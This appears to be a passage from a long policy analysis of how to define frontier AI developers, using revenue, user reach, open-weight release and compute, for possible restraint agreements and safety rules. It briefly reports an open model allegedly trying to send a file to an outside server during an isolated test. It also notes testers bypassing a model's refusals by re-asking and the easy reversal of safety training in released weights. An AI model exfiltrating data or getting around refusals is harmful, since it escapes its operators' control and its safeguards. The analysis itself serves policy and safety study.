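| Revenue, 2025 | Over $12 billion (forecast) | $4.59 billion | Up to 28% | Up to 1.7 |

OpenAI had fifty times as much traffic as Anthropic but less than three times as much revenue in 2025, if its $12 billion forecast for that year was about right. Anthropic then earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a Bloomberg figure that the blogger thezvi repeats in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is more than OpenAI had forecast for all of 2025, although OpenAI has also grown since.

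The choice of measure also changes which company looks likely to break an agreement. In the repeated game, the discount factor a company needs to keep to the agreement is 1 minus its share of the joint profit. If shares of traffic were used as shares of profit, Anthropic would need 0.98 in a two-company agreement with OpenAI, and almost nothing would keep it in the agreement. With its 28% share of revenue, it would need 0.72. Neither traffic nor revenue measures profit, but revenue is closer to it.

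Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. More than 11,900 customers, including more than half of the Fortune 500, each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million.

Its revenue was roughly $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of that, or about $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each. A customer count would give each of them the same weight as a person with a monthly subscription.

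An HHI for all business spending on AI would need comparable revenue figures from every seller, and these are hard to get for the large technology companies. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but this includes storage, databases and other services unrelated to Gemini. Rijo reports that Google's API handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40% more than three months earlier. However, token counts measure volume rather than value, since a cheap model may process many tokens for little money.

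Revenue can also lag well behind capability. At the end of February 2025, Anthropic was within six months of the leader on Epoch's index. Its most recent full-year revenue was $386 million, below the $500 million that state AI laws use as one of their tests. A $500 million cut-off based on revenue alone would have missed one of the main frontier developers.

### One company's model inside another's product

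Apple's agreement with OpenAI let iPhone users get ChatGPT's answers through Apple's assistant, Siri, as described in PYMNTS's *Musk Firms Drop Apple Antitrust Suit but Continue Case Against OpenAI* (2026). Someone who gets an answer this way could count as Apple's user, OpenAI's user or both.

Counting users toward the company whose interface they use would make Apple a frontier developer because it passes on OpenAI's answers. X and xAI's complaint describes Apple as having no generative AI chatbot of its own. For collective restraint, it makes more sense to count these users toward OpenAI, which decides whether a better model becomes available. For shared safety practices, both companies matter, because Apple controls how its customers reach the model and what warnings they see.

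Attributing users to the model's developer is awkward because a developer's reach can change without any user doing anything. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was ending its relationship with Cursor, an AI coding company, after Musk's SpaceX bought it. Programmers who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor can keep using Cursor, but they will become another developer's users.

Adding up revenue along such a chain also counts some money twice. If a software company pays a developer $60 for model access and charges its own customers $100, the two companies report $160 in combined revenue, although customers spent only $100. The same happens between developers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and thezvi quotes a plan to spend $111 billion on Google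 cloud contracts. Some of what businesses pay for Claude therefore appears again in Google Cloud's revenue. In a table of market shares that used both figures, Anthropic's growth would make Google look larger.

### Europe's 45-million-user threshold

The European Union already regulates one AI chatbot because of its reach. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in this tier. The European Commission classes it as a "Very Large Online Search Engine" in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

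OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT search, about 3.5 times the threshold (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that this figure covers only part of ChatGPT's use. They had argued in 2023 that the law could treat ChatGPT as a search engine once it could search the whole web.

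The Commission reasoned similarly. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes it calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web to answer a prompt. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* points out that this test depends on what a service does, whatever its owner calls it. Other assistants with web search could therefore receive the same classification once they have enough European users.

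OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce risks to minors, mental health, elections and public security, have an outside auditor check its work every year, and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or $2.1 billion for a company with Anthropic's twelve-month revenue of $35 billion. These duties resemble shared safety practices, and none requires OpenAI to train more slowly.

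The top tier of the DSA would make an odd list of frontier developers. The Commission added Reddit (57.2 million users) and the games platform Roblox (46.6 million) on the same day as ChatGPT. Alibaba would be on the list because of its shopping site AliExpress, not its Qwen models. A developer could also leave the list while its models were improving, since the Commission can withdraw a designation if a service stays below 45 million users for a whole year.

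The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the market power of large technology companies, also covers virtual assistants. *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission had designated none of them by September 2026. In March, European broadcasters had asked the Commission to designate assistants including Siri by a route that does not depend on user numbers, which it had already used for Apple's iPadOS. An agreement among AI developers could include a similar exception, letting members invite a capable company with few users.

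### The chatbot market in xAI's lawsuit

X and xAI's August 2025 lawsuit concerns OpenAI's power over customers. In their complaint, they propose "generative AI chatbots" in the United States, or alternatively worldwide, as a relevant market. They distinguish these chatbots from earlier programs such as ELIZA (1966), which recognised keywords and replied from prepared scripts.

X and xAI say that OpenAI's documents contain a plan to double the price of its Plus subscription over four years, and they cite this as direct evidence of market power. The price would rise by an average of 19% a year, nearly four times the 5% that authorities often use in the hypothetical monopolist test. The plan would support defining a narrow market if OpenAI expected subscribers to stay while rivals' terms remained the same. But the plan alone does not show that customers would accept worse terms, because AI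 products can change a lot in four years and a company may expect to charge twice as much for one that does far more.

The European decision on ChatGPT suggests a wider market. If people use chatbots and search engines for the same purpose, OpenAI competes with Google Search, and its share of the combined market is probably much smaller than 80%. In July 2026 the Commission also decided that some chatbots with search functions can obtain Google's search data under the Digital Markets Act, a measure meant to help Google's rivals. Neither decision defines a market for competition law, but OpenAI could argue in court that chatbots and search engines are substitutes.

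No court has yet ruled on whether the chatbot market exists. Judge Mark Pittman denied Apple's and OpenAI's motions to dismiss X Corp's lawsuit, in an order reproduced by 9to5Mac. He warned against reading the order as a judgment on the merits, according to CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*. In September 2026, Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI.

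OpenAI has since asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that its iPhone deal is not exclusive. Musk's companies replied that a jury should settle that question, Koenig reported in *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case* (2026). The trial is due to start on 15 March 2027 and should last three or four days, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). If OpenAI wins on exclusivity, the court may never need to define the market.

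In their complaint, X and xAI argue that a chatbot with more users receives more prompts, which its developer uses to improve its models and so attract more users. If this feedback loop, or data network effect, were strong, the number of users would also predict which company was about to take the lead in capability.

Later evidence does not fit a strong version of this argument. Anthropic led Epoch's index in August 2026, little more than a year after Claude had 2% of ChatGPT's traffic. xAI carried out the largest known training run of 2025 while its lawyers were arguing that Grok lacked the users it needed to improve. A developer can evidently reach the frontier without a mass audience, although user data may still help, and Claude's business customers provide plenty of it.

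### Reputation as a reason to keep promises

The best argument for defining the frontier by reach is that developers with many users and large revenues are easier to hold to a voluntary agreement. No authority enforces such an agreement, so it depends partly on what a company would lose if people found out that it had cheated. Journalists and regulators closely watch a well-known developer with hundreds of millions of users. Its business customers can also put pressure on it. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and that many large clients had no long-term contract. If two customers that large insisted on outside audits, Anthropic would find it hard to refuse.

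Public companies also have to publish accounts, so anyone can now check Anthropic's revenue against a legal filing, whereas its training compute has only been estimated by outsiders. Members could therefore verify which companies meet a revenue cut-off, which is some advantage even if revenue is the wrong measure.

But customers can leave over a weaker model as well as over a scandal. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $11.56 billion, about 144% more than in the first. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which is still fast. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to models that customers liked less than OpenAI's, though concerns about data retention and the season may have contributed. If thezvi is right, Anthropic lost a lot of growth by falling behind for one quarter, and a company that slowed its development alone could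 expect to lose more.

thezvi also reads the prospectus as a statement that Anthropic will let in embedded evaluators by itself but will pace the frontier only if the industry does so together. Reputation therefore seems sufficient for some shared practices, but not for restraint. Publicity can even make restraint riskier, because well-known companies are easy to sue over an alleged slowdown, as four of them have learned. One of the four, SpaceXAI, is trying to send its part of that case to arbitration, according to Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*.

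A more basic objection is that a developer can advance the frontier without customers. Suppose a company keeps its best model private and uses it only to speed up its own research. It would reach no users, but each month its next model might be further ahead of everyone else's. This is already a concern at companies with customers. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Anthropic warned investors that using AI in its own research could make its models improve faster than its safety work.

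Developers can also decide whether to hold back long before a model has users. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. A definition based on reach would miss both the delay and a rival's decision to train a similar model. By the time the rival had enough users to qualify, the delay might already have been pointless.

### Which developers qualify

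Gemini has the largest user base, with a billion monthly users worldwide, so a relative cut-off at one tenth of that would be 100 million. For revenue, the table uses a fixed cut-off of $500 million a year from AI models and services. "Yes" means that a published figure is above the cut-off, and "probably" is a judgment based on how widely the company distributes or sells AI.

| Developer | Over 100 million monthly users | Over $500 million a year | Main evidence |
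|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 159.1 million search users in the EU alone; $3.7 billion revenue in 2024 |
| Google | Yes | Probably | One billion Gemini users; AI sales are part of Google Cloud's total |
| Anthropic | Unknown | Yes | 2% of ChatGPT's traffic in May 2025; $4.59 billion revenue in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Probably | Probably | Copilot in Windows and office software |
| Meta | Probably | Unknown | Assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook |
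| Amazon | Unknown | Probably | Sells access to AI models through its cloud business |
| ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek | Possibly | Unknown | Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek chatbots |
| SpaceXAI | Unknown | Unknown | X and xAI described Grok as short of users in 2025 |
| Nvidia | Unknown | Unknown | Earns its money mainly from chips |
| Mistral, Cohere, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei | Unknown | Unknown | No comparable figures |

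Two developers certainly meet the user threshold, four probably do, and the number could reach seven with the three Chinese chatbot companies. Two certainly meet the revenue threshold, and five probably do. Only OpenAI has published figures above both thresholds.

These lists are useful for shared safety practices that protect ordinary users. If the 2025 shares are still roughly right, common tests and audits at OpenAI and Google alone would cover most American chatbot use. Including Anthropic would add a large part of the business market.

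If Claude's audience is still below the cut-off, the user list excludes Anthropic and would not work for collective restraint. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta could not hold back the frontier for even a month by stopping, because Anthropic was already ahead of them on Epoch's index in August 2026. The five probable members of the revenue list, which include Anthropic, could hold back the frontier for 4.4 months by stopping completely. OpenAI and Anthropic could have done so for just as long by themselves, so Google, Microsoft and Amazon would add no time.

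## Defining the frontier by open availability

Counts of users and revenue can miss a developer whose models run on other companies' servers. Once a company publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone who downloads them can offer the model to customers without telling the developer. A definition based on open availability covers six of the twenty developers, ten of them, or too many people to list, depending on how it treats open-weight models.

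### Degrees of openness

Between a company secret and a free download there are several intermediate arrangements. The table runs from the least open to the most open.

| What the developer offers | What others can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access for approved customers | Use the model after passing a check | Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
| Public access through servers | Use the model until the developer cuts them off | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
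| Weights under a restrictive licence | Run and modify the model, within limits on commercial use | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 |
| Weights under a permissive licence | Run, modify and sell the model | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 |
| Weights, training data and code | All of that, and also study and repeat the training | A Swiss consortium's national model |

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic can sell Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations because it keeps the weights private.

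Anyone can download Muse Spark Open, but a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to it, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek's licences have no such requirement, and neither does the Apache 2.0 licence Meta chose for the much smaller Muse Glimmer, which Kitson (2026) describes in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. A licence gives Meta some influence over cloud companies that want to host its model, but very little over criminals who have a copy.

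People often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, also expects developers to explain what data they used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included this information. Mozilla's example of fuller disclosure is the Swiss model in the table, which a public consortium trained on public supercomputers.

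One company's models can also differ in openness. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra through its servers, but in August 2025 it published the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b. Google did the same with Gemma 4 in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's model list. In the counts below, a developer is closed if it withholds the weights of its best model.

### Closed developers, trainers and holders

People who argue about open models often conflate three groups: companies that keep their best models closed, companies that train strong open or closed models, and everyone who has a copy of a strong model.

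Closed developers are the easiest to list. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released a total of eight models that nobody can download. Meta also keeps its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. SpaceXAI probably belongs with them, since Epoch lists Grok 4 as available only through an API, though the evidence for its newer models is thinner. Including SpaceXAI, there are six closed developers. When Mozilla looked at the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September, their closed models held the top four places and open models held the next four. A definition that counts only closed developers works if the frontier ends at fourth place.

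Counting everyone who trains a strong model adds Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which were within twelve months of the leader on Epoch's index in August. It also adds Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. That makes ten of the twenty developers. Thinking Machines, the start-up outside the twenty that was 10.6 months behind the leader in August, is an eleventh. The count is a minimum, because Epoch had no recent score for several companies. Mistral could also qualify, because its Large 4 was 10 to 33 months behind in early November, depending on the assumed pace of progress. This is the capability definition without an exemption for developers that give their models away.

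Nobody can count the holders of an open model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven companies that offered the model on its first day: Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI. Together with the eleven trainers, that makes eighteen companies after the launch of one model. Anyone else could download it from four websites and run it on two Apple desktop computers. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones.

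Download totals would not show how many copies of an open-weight model exist. One download can become thousands of copies, while a company's automated systems may download the same file every time they start a server. Use is a little easier to observe. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests on to many models, and in August 2026 eight of its ten most used models were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. DeepSeek took first place by number of requests that month, after Google held it for 51 weeks. These figures leave out everyone who buys directly from a developer or runs a private copy.

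Those who hold a model's weights can also use them to make new models. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, made Vicuna, which Epoch lists as an open-weight model from June 2023, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama. Such a group adds to the number of models without the means to train a frontier base model. The rapid spread of open models is therefore weak evidence of how many companies could train the next frontier base model.

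### How far behind open models are

Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

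That is a lenient test, since the open model could pass while losing in up to 95% of them. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for cyberattacks in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released before them. One part of the evaluation used 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. The easiest suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest needed an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model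 had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about twenty machines, which would have taken a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not led the field in cyber skills even when it was new. AISI gives this result less weight because it had few simulated networks, and those networks had no defenders.

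AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four. The results are compatible, because AISI and Epoch measured different skills and the period Epoch studied ended before Zhipu released GLM-5.2.

The cyber lag may have grown since AISI compared the Chinese models with closed ones from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match them. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, The Decoder reported.

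The most recent general estimate of the lag is shorter than Epoch's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Under the catch-up formula, followers would catch up in a time equal to their current lag if the leaders stopped completely, and in twice that time if the leaders worked at half speed.

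| Estimate | Lag | Full stop | Half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, stricter comparison | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| AISI, cyber skills, July 2026 | 4–7 months | 4–7 months | 8–14 months |
| Raschka, best open model, 3 December 2026 | 3.1 months | 3.1 months | 6.1 months |
| Raschka, best American open model, same day | 5.8 months | 5.8 months | 11.6 months |

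The formula assumes smooth progress, but new models arrive in jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later only because time had passed. Other major open releases were up to 175 days behind on the day their weights came out. Anthropic set the current record with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. An open model that matches it after 64 to 175 days would arrive between mid-January and early May 2027. A full stop that began on 3 December would then last between six weeks and five months.

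Open models may also improve faster than closed ones. Mozilla used METR's measurements of task length to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The length of task that open models could handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, so open models would be progressing 1.41 times as fast. Open models would catch up in 3.1 months if closed developers stopped completely, in 4.8 months if closed developers slowed to half speed, and in 10.7 months if nobody slowed down. This is better treated as a pessimistic case, because Mozilla calls its calculation simplified and the slight widening of the gap that Epoch measured doesn't fit with such rapid catching up.

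### Why a release cannot be undone

Suppose two companies outside the agreement match the members' withheld model after four months. One sells access through its servers and the other publishes the weights. Two months later, the members persuade both to join. The closed company can switch its model off, ending public access after two months. The open company can stop publishing new models, but people who downloaded the old one still have it.

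A closed developer can limit misuse by monitoring requests, blocking dangerous ones, banning users or withdrawing the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, because others can redistribute them and run them on private systems. This also changes the repeated game, because firms can return to high prices after an ordinary price war and recover most of what they lost, while renewed cooperation after a release can protect only unpublished models.

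Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish it, but someone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI's testers did not need to do so with V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task, because they got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and reports strong results, but these do not show how the model would behave after someone had deliberately modified it.

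Leaving a skill out of a model's training may work better than training the model not to use it. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba kept training data about finding and fixing software flaws but removed data meant to improve attack skills. Someone with the weights of such a model would have to train it in the missing skill. However, a model that is good at finding flaws already has some of the skill needed to exploit them.

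One open release therefore ends any attempt to keep a capability out of public reach. But a delay of four to seven months is still useful if the members want time to repair software before attackers can use the same capability. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and the restrictions on Mythos 5.2 make sense on that view.

Open developers could promise to publish their weights later, which would be easier than promising to slow down. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights at the end of that month. Meta launched Muse Spark in April and published the weights of a version of it in October, six months later. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu also waited six months, the lag for downloadable models would grow from about four months to nine or ten, without anyone having to train more slowly. The developers could sell access in the meantime,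 but they would lose some of their appeal to customers who want to run a model themselves and may have chosen them mainly for that reason.

### Limits on open models

Few companies train strong open models, so the number of extra parties to an agreement may be manageable. Of the twenty developers, only Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Amazon both publish the weights of their best model and are clearly within a year of the leader. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $6 million at 2024 prices. Many companies could afford that, so the cost of the final training run does not explain why so few train strong open models. The experiments before it, and the researchers who design them, presumably cost far more.

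Running a large model at scale also takes a lot of hardware. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and the two desktop computers Meta recommends have a combined terabyte of memory. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that operating such models at scale can require significant computing resources and expertise. In Mozilla's survey, developers named infrastructure costs as an obstacle most often, and open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

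Chips may become harder to get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. A shortage would affect closed developers too, but a company that owns data centres would be in a better position than one that has to rent chips to run a model it downloaded.

None of this would stop a small group of attackers. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A chip shortage limits how many people can use an open model every day much more than it limits how many could use one for a single attack.

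Some developers have also become less open as they approached the frontier. In 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which was only 71 days behind the leading closed models. In 2026 it kept Muse Wonder closed, and Alexandr Wang of Meta said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November but promised smaller open versions, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Stan's report contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Epoch lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API, so Alibaba had begun withholding flagship weights by then.

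Amazon has moved the other way. Its best model on Epoch's August list was Nova Pro, from 2024, and Ergo now leads the American open-weight models. Perhaps companies open their models when they are behind and need attention, and close them when they have something worth selling. That would help explain why open models stay a few months behind, since a developer that catches up leaves the group. It would also make the open-weight lag a poor measure of how far behind all outsiders are, because it would exclude a company like Alibaba once it closed its best model.

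A closed model is not necessarily ahead of open ones. In Alibaba's own tests, its closed Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well below the 67.2 scored by Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1.

Openness has safety benefits. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to model weights. In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere said that Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba, but other companies can download the model and check the claim. They could not check a similar claim about Qwen4-Max this way. Members of an agreement could also test an outside developer's model as thoroughly as they liked if it were open, whereas the developer of a closed model could block their accounts.

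Kitson reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta itself keeps its most powerful model, Muse Wonder, secret. His concern still applies to restraint, because if members stopped releasing models but kept training them, the public could not examine the most capable systems.

### The twenty developers by access

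The table combines data on access in November and early December 2026 with the capability estimates above. A strong model is one within twelve months of the leader.

| Developer | Best recent model | Closed developer? | Trains a strong model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba | Closed, with weaker open models | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | Probably closed | Probably | Yes |
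| Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu | Open weights | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Open weights | No | Yes, since December |
| Mistral | Open weights | No | Possibly |
| MiniMax and Nvidia | Not established | Unknown | Not on the August scores |
| Microsoft and Baidu | Not established, though both have published weights | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cohere, ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei | Not established | Unknown | Unknown |

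Baidu is in the table because it published the weights of a lower-cost model in November, as PYMNTS reported. All twenty developers would count as holders, since two desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open.

An agreement among the six closed developers would be small enough to negotiate, but if they stopped completely, Moonshot could catch up in about three months. The members would probably lose business well before that. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

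The trainers could stop for much longer. On the August scores, the ten trainers among the twenty developers could stop for 10.6 months before Thinking Machines caught up. If it joined them, all eleven could stop for 12.6 months before MiniMax caught up. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, because eleven firms is the repeated game's limit and four of the eleven are Chinese. But an agreement to hold back future models would need only the trainers, since a company that just hosts models cannot release the next Kimi.

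Collective restraint among all holders is not feasible. In the repeated game, a thousand equal parties could sustain it only if the interest rate were at most 0.1% per period, and most actual holders are anonymous. For models that are already public, shared safety practices are the only option left. The seven companies that hosted Muse Spark Open at its launch could agree to watch for attacks and share what they find. This would protect the public from some of their customers, but not from someone running a private copy on two desktop computers.

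## Rules that combine criteria or look at the whole company

Compute, capability, reach and openness each leave out companies that another measure includes. Lawmakers often respond by combining two measures, while some researchers would rather look at the whole company than at its models. The number of companies a combined rule covers depends heavily on whether a company must meet both criteria or just one.

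### Both criteria or either one

Take six invented firms. Cedar is a start-up spending its investors' money, and Dogwood is a large retailer with an unimpressive AI division.

| Firm | Largest training run | Revenue last year | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $20 billion | 0 |
| Birch | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $3 billion | 2 |
| Cedar | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $50 million | 3 |
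| Dogwood | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $90 billion | 20 |
| Elm | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $800 million | 5 |
| Fir | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $100 million | 4 |

Four firms have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and four have more than $500 million in revenue. Only Alder, Birch and Dogwood meet both criteria. A rule that requires only one of them covers five firms (4 + 4 − 3), everyone except Fir.

Neither list would work for a six-month stop. If the three firms that meet both criteria stopped completely, Cedar would catch up after three months. If the five that meet at least one criterion stopped, Fir would catch up after four. A six-month stop needs every firm except Dogwood to take part, yet Dogwood is on both lists. Replacing "and" with "or" cannot solve this, because neither compute nor revenue measures how far behind a firm is.

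### The state two-part test

Laws in three American states combine compute and revenue criteria. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that all three use the same definitions.

SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state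 summaries of their risk assessments.

Of the invented firms, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood would be frontier developers, and all but Cedar would be large ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the revenue test as a condition for any coverage. The statute does not support that reading, since Cedar would fail the test and still have the lighter duties.

A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A laboratory with no sales is therefore "large" if it belongs to a supermarket chain with $10 billion in revenue. This stops a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The test also measures the resources behind a developer more than the reach of its AI products.

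Using the previous year's revenue creates a delay. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was below the cut-off, so if SB 53 had applied in 2025, the company would have avoided the heavier duties all year. By the time the law took effect, Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about nine times the cut-off.

The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and qualifies. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that post-training could put a model over the threshold.

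The rule is less clear when a company modifies someone else's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and improves it with another 10²³. The statute counts the computing power "the person has used", which suggests that the start-up does not become a frontier developer. Cooley nevertheless advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether they are covered. If only a company's own computing counts, it could turn a strong open-weight model into a dangerous one and stay outside both tiers.

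### What New York removed

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley and JD Supra, the original law set several conditions based on the cost of compute.

| | Original law | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Model distilled from a frontier model | Covered if its compute cost over $5 million | Covered only if it passes 10²⁶ itself |
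| Developer with the heaviest duties | Over $5 million spent on one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Over $500 million in annual revenue, with affiliates |

Models no longer had to meet the $100 million condition to count as frontier models, so more could qualify, although removing distillation as an alternative way to qualify had the opposite effect. The third change helps companies like Cedar. If Cedar had spent $150 million on compute, it would have been a large developer under the original law but not under the amended one. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that legislators had originally chosen compute costs because most AI developers did not yet have much revenue.

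The distillation rule would have helped identify outsiders that learn from the leaders. CSIS thinks legislators probably added it because of DeepSeek's R1, but sees a weakness in naming one technique, since the rule would not have covered a developer that found some other way to make a small model very capable.

The amendments also removed a mandatory yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing models that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban could have forced a company to withhold a model. The remaining rules mostly resemble shared safety practices. Illinois does require independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

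New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, also requires large frontier developers to register and the state to publish a list of those registered. This would be the first official list of companies that meet the two-part test, although registration is not due until 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company it covers.

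### Designation in the European Union

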